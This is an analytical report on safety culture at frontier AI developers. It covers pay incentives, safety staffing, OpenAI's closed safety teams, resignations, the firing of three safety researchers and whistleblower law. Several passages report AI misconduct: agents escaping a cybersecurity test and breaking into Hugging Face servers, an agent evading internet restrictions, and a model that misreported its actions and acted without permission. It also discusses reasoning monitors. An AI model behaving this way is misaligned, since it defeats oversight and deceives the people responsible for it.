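Engineers at frontier developers often receive much of their pay in company shares or rights to them. It is unclear whether any of these companies also ties bonuses or promotion to safety. Companies that signed the European code of practice promised to give their risk teams incentives to estimate risk correctly, but outsiders cannot tell from that promise whether delaying a launch helps or harms a tester's career.

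Chen and colleagues found that share options for ordinary staff lowered injury rates, which is only partly encouraging for AI developers. They thought options persuade people to stay and to look out for one another. Keeping staff should help an AI developer too, because experienced people remember how earlier tests went wrong. Looking out for colleagues helps much less when a careless launch mostly harms people outside the company. Staff who hold shares may even resent a colleague who delays a profitable launch.

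Suppose an engineer holds shares worth $1 million, and delaying a launch by a month would lower the company's value by 1 per cent, costing the engineer $10,000. Suppose the delay would also remove a 2 per cent chance of an accident that would cut the company's value by a quarter. Removing that risk is worth 0.5 per cent of the company's value, or $5,000 to the engineer, who is therefore financially better off if the launch goes ahead. This holds even if the accident would also do billions of dollars of damage to outsiders, unless courts, customers or regulators make the company pay for it. Shares give staff the same financial interests as other shareholders, so they encourage staff to protect outsiders only to the extent that harming them would lower the company's value.

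Shares can also discourage criticism. Until 2024 OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to disparage the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Those shares were often most of their pay, so this was a very large explicit incentive to stay silent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

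In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). As a US listed company, it would have to publish how it pays its top executives, but not what earns an engineer promotion. It would also face analysts' quarterly forecasts, and Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at companies that only just met theirs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Staff will learn whether safety research counts as a side quest from which projects get people and computing power.

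### People and computing power

In March 2026 a Bloomberg columnist reported that the leading developers had declined to say how many of their staff worked on safety. The columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate. According to the column as republished in Mint, the firm put the number at 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about one in thirty of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

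Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people doing safety-related work. The count was generous in some ways, since it included temporary research fellows and participants in schemes that pay outsiders for finding bugs. But it could not include anyone whose safety work does not appear in public sources, and many engineers at these companies share the vague job title "member of technical staff".

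OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but none offered another figure. xAI did not reply. Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, which said the number "materially understates" how many of its staff work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. This is a fair objection, since an engineer who builds a filter against weapons requests may never appear in a search for safety staff. But even if Glass.ai had missed two of every three safety workers, safety workers would still make up only about a tenth of the total.

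The share of staff who work on safety is also a weak measure of whether there are enough of them. The hospital studies compared the number of nurses with the number of patients. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be testing hours per model, or the number of people monitoring each thousand agents. If a company hires 500 salespeople, the share falls even though the company does as much testing as before. If it releases models twice as often with the same testers, each model gets half the testing time, but the share doesn't change.

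Safety researchers need computing power because they test their ideas by training and running models. In 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024. Transformer quotes him saying that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team the same week. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received the promised share of computing power, and that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024.

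OpenAI's 20 per cent promise was more precise than most of what companies say about safety, but while people on the team could see whether it was being kept, outsiders could not. Each quarter, a developer could publish the share of its computing power that it uses for safety research. Companies would argue about what counts as safety research, as they do about what counts as safety staff, but a figure measured the same way every time would at least show whether the share was rising or falling.

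### The safety teams that OpenAI closed or merged

OpenAI reorganised several safety teams, starting with Superalignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported one of the later cases, and The Next Web's coverage of the July 2026 merger lists the earlier ones. In the table, AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.

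| Team | Its task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI systems more capable than people | Closed in May 2024, with its work spread across research |
| AGI Readiness | Judging how prepared OpenAI and the world were for much more capable AI | Closed in October 2024, when its leader resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity | Disbanded in February 2026 after 16 months; its seven staff moved to other teams |
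| Safety organisation | Safety work on OpenAI's models | Merged into research in July 2026, as its head left |
| Preparedness | Assessing whether models could cause catastrophes | Reportedly disbanded at the end of July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

The Preparedness team matters far more than the Mission Alignment team, because it did the work that OpenAI's main safety framework depends on. The Mission Alignment team was the closest thing to a values programme, but seven people promoting a mission probably had little influence on how engineers tested models.

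The facts about Preparedness are also the least certain. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web repeated the report, then added OpenAI's denial and admitted that it should have asked the company for comment first. OpenAI said that it had leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both sides seem to agree that different people are now responsible for different dangers, but they seem to disagree about whether a team still exists.

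There is a reasonable case for spreading safety staff across other teams. Colleagues may send warnings to a central team and then forget them, and its members may be too far from the engineering to spot problems early. The American banks that took more risk after appointing chief risk officers offer some support. But those officers also wanted higher profits, and a specialist in the team that ships the product is more likely to share its goals. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also supports keeping work that is hard to measure in a separate job. Spreading specialists out can work if someone outside the product team decides their pay and promotion, and if they can stop a launch without that team's consent. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it meets either condition.

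OpenAI still seemed able to delay a model after this. In early August it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a threshold the company calls critical. In late September it cancelled a release. Outsiders cannot tell who made these decisions, or whether the older structure would have led to them sooner.

Changing the head of safety often may do harm. Workers judge a leader's priorities from a pattern of decisions, and staff who get a new head of safety every few months see few decisions from each one. Dylan Scandinaro, for example, led Preparedness for about five months before moving to a narrower job on AI that improves itself.

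### Robinson's account of the pace

David Robinson, who compared AI companies unfavourably with nuclear plants and airports, worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express. In October 2026 he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

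Robinson objects mainly to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him tracing this to "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", an attitude he thinks comes naturally to people who have succeeded through confidence. He asks companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. Before anyone builds much more capable systems, he also wants new science to ensure that they make safe choices when nobody is looking. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson said he should have stayed to fight for change, but that the speed of work made this nearly impossible.

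OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. This does not really answer Robinson's point about how the company works between pauses, since a company could pause occasionally and still rush the rest of its work.

A serious argument for iterative deployment is that small early failures teach a company how to prevent larger ones. Site reliability engineers accept outages for much the same reason. The method depends on failures being small enough to recover from, and Robinson argues that they soon may not be. Whether he is right depends less on OpenAI's culture than on how dangerous its next models are, and experts disagree about that.

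One reported episode supports his description of the pace. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this from a letter to OpenAI by 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives, who had taken it from The New York Times.

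That account is two steps removed from the people involved, so its details could be wrong. The lawmakers noted that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August. If the account is accurate, the employees spoke up, which is what values programmes aim for, but the executives put the schedule first, as the supervisor at the chemical plant did when the crew was running late.

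OpenAI has since introduced new monitors, which raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the breach. That is an improvement, but the engineers who built the monitors already knew what the agents had done, so a fairer test would use an incident they had never seen.

### Launches delayed and training paused

A cancelled launch is better evidence of a company's priorities than a statement, because it costs money. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It announced the decision a day before its annual conference for software developers, where it has often presented new models. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for this reason.

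Jain gave two reasons for holding off on the release. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had or had not done. It was also more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe. She described a trade-off, since a model that stops to ask too often is lazy and less useful. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a quotation in the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

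The week before, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. By late October the pause also covered testing and tool use, according to the House Democrats, who asked OpenAI to keep it in place until independent oversight exists.

These decisions count in OpenAI's favour, and staff who saw a launch cancelled for safety reasons have good reason to expect it could happen again. But the decisions came after a summer of incidents that had drawn in regulators, Congress and the press, when releasing a deceptive model might have done the company more harm than holding it back. GPT-6.1 Astra was also worse than the model it would have replaced, at least on the points Jain described. Holding back a model is harder when it behaves better than its predecessor but is still too dangerous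 because it can do more. And a company that normally puts the schedule first can be cautious for a few months after an accident, as Boeing's history shows.

In the March column in Mint, former staff at several companies said they had rarely seen a developer hold back a model over safety. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". He gave no example that an outsider could check, but his note suggests that production pressure exists beyond OpenAI, even at the company that scored highest for its published framework.

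### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation OpenAI had asked to examine it. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what led to this. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read that text for signs of misbehaviour. Over the summer Balesni argued inside OpenAI that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, had drafted a similar proposal. On 1 September the news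 site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of the model's reasoning.

OpenAI then looked for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. The table lists the reasons they say they were given, taken from the same report and from *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The reason given to Balesni appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by whistleblower advocates.

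| Person dismissed | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets first |
| Wang | She had read an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access and not removed it when she asked; she opened one message by mistake and reported it |

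All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, saying that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. They asked the company to keep its models' reasoning readable and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

OpenAI responded the next day with a statement, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and agreed that models should remain possible to monitor. A spokeswoman told the Journal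 that nobody had approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She added that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said what the further breach was. It may have good reasons, since employers rarely publish the details of a dismissal and these details might reveal the secrets in question. Both accounts could also be partly right. People who regularly talk to outside investigators may well break a confidentiality rule, and an employer that finds them troublesome may enforce the rule more strictly against them than against others.

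Koch and two fellow advocates point out that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers only two days after signing the White House accord, which promises outside auditing. The timing looks bad but proves little about motive, because OpenAI had begun its investigation and inspected the phones before it signed. Their stronger argument is that OpenAI had promised to share information with outside evaluators and then dismissed Korbak, who had been a point of contact for one of them. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary by thezvi that is sympathetic to the three, adds the earlier case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner says the company used this as a pretext after he took security concerns to the board.

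OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of open dissent before October. Balesni had written publicly, as an employee, that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have dismissed them simply for holding these opinions.

The dismissals affect the remaining staff in the same way whatever OpenAI's real reasons were. An engineer who sees three colleagues lose their jobs without a clear explanation cannot tell which act led to it, so the cautious response is to avoid outside experts altogether. The survey of apprentice carpenters found a similar link between punishment and silence. The only evidence of fear at OpenAI so far comes from the dismissed researchers, who say former colleagues have told them about it. They have an interest in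 making this claim, but they are also the people worried colleagues would be most likely to tell.

Clear rules about what staff can share would remove some of the fear. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff much the same access to its systems as employees have. It told its own staff to share information with them except in listed categories, such as the design of its models. An engineer with that list can talk freely with METR about everything else. OpenAI said in October that it had run a pilot with METR and Redwood researchers inside the company, though METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. An independent person could also read the evidence about the dismissals in confidence and state publicly whether raising concerns had played any part. Staff would learn more from that than from either side's letters.

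### Legal protection and open letters

The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. California's SB 53 already forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a dismissed employee shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

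SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices that another team skipped a test may have to rely on more general laws. It also doesn't protect disclosures to independent organisations such as METR and Redwood. The contacts that seem to have troubled OpenAI were with such organisations, so the law would be of limited help to a researcher in Balesni's position. Companies have promised to work more closely with outside evaluators, but SB 53 does not yet protect staff who share concerns with them.

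Employees can also protect each other by acting together. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow the most advanced AI development. Wang, who signed it, later counted 1,386 names and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers. Her guess is plausible, since 1,386 would be about 13 per cent of the 11,000 people at the four companies Glass.ai covered, and some signatories probably worked elsewhere.

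The letter shows that a sizeable minority of staff want slower development and were willing to say so where their employers could see. It is much weaker evidence about whether one of them could delay a launch. Signing alongside a thousand others is far safer than telling a manager that a release should wait, and the signatories asked governments to slow every company at once, which would not put any signatory's employer behind its competitors.

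Staff used their collective power more forcefully, though for another purpose, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. According to Transformer, 95 per cent of employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. He was back within days. Kokotajlo, Leike and Aschenbrenner, all of whom later left, appear not to have signed. A developer's experts are so hard to replace that a united staff can overrule its board, and a similar majority could presumably stop a launch that it thought dangerous. This has not happened, perhaps because most staff have not thought any launch dangerous enough, or because most of them own shares.

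### What former employees can and cannot show

Much of what the public knows about AI developers comes from people who resigned or lost their jobs, and they differ from those who stayed. Employees who leave contented seldom write publicly about it. Those who do write have often fallen out with their managers, and some have since joined or started a rival company. Current staff have reasons to keep quiet, including their shares, their careers and what happened to colleagues who spoke out.

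Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, ten leave in a year and four of those publish criticism. Those four could be the only critics, or they could be four of 60 who hold the same view, with the other 56 saying nothing. More published criticism would not settle which is true, because the amount depends on how easy it is to speak out as well as on how many people are unhappy.

Departure counts that include everyone are more informative than individual accounts. The loss of half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff by August 2024 is harder to attribute to a few malcontents, although its significance depends on how many other employees left over the same period. Specific claims are also more useful than general ones, such as that a culture is broken, which nobody can check. An outsider with access could check, for example, whether executives responded to a warning about monitoring by citing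 the ship date.

The companies already hold most of the missing facts, such as how safety staff fared against other engineers in the last round of promotions. The experts who examined Boeing read documents and interviewed current employees, and the auditors whom six AI companies have agreed to hire could do the same. They could also interview everyone who leaves a safety job, including those who would never write about it publicly, and report the answers anonymously.
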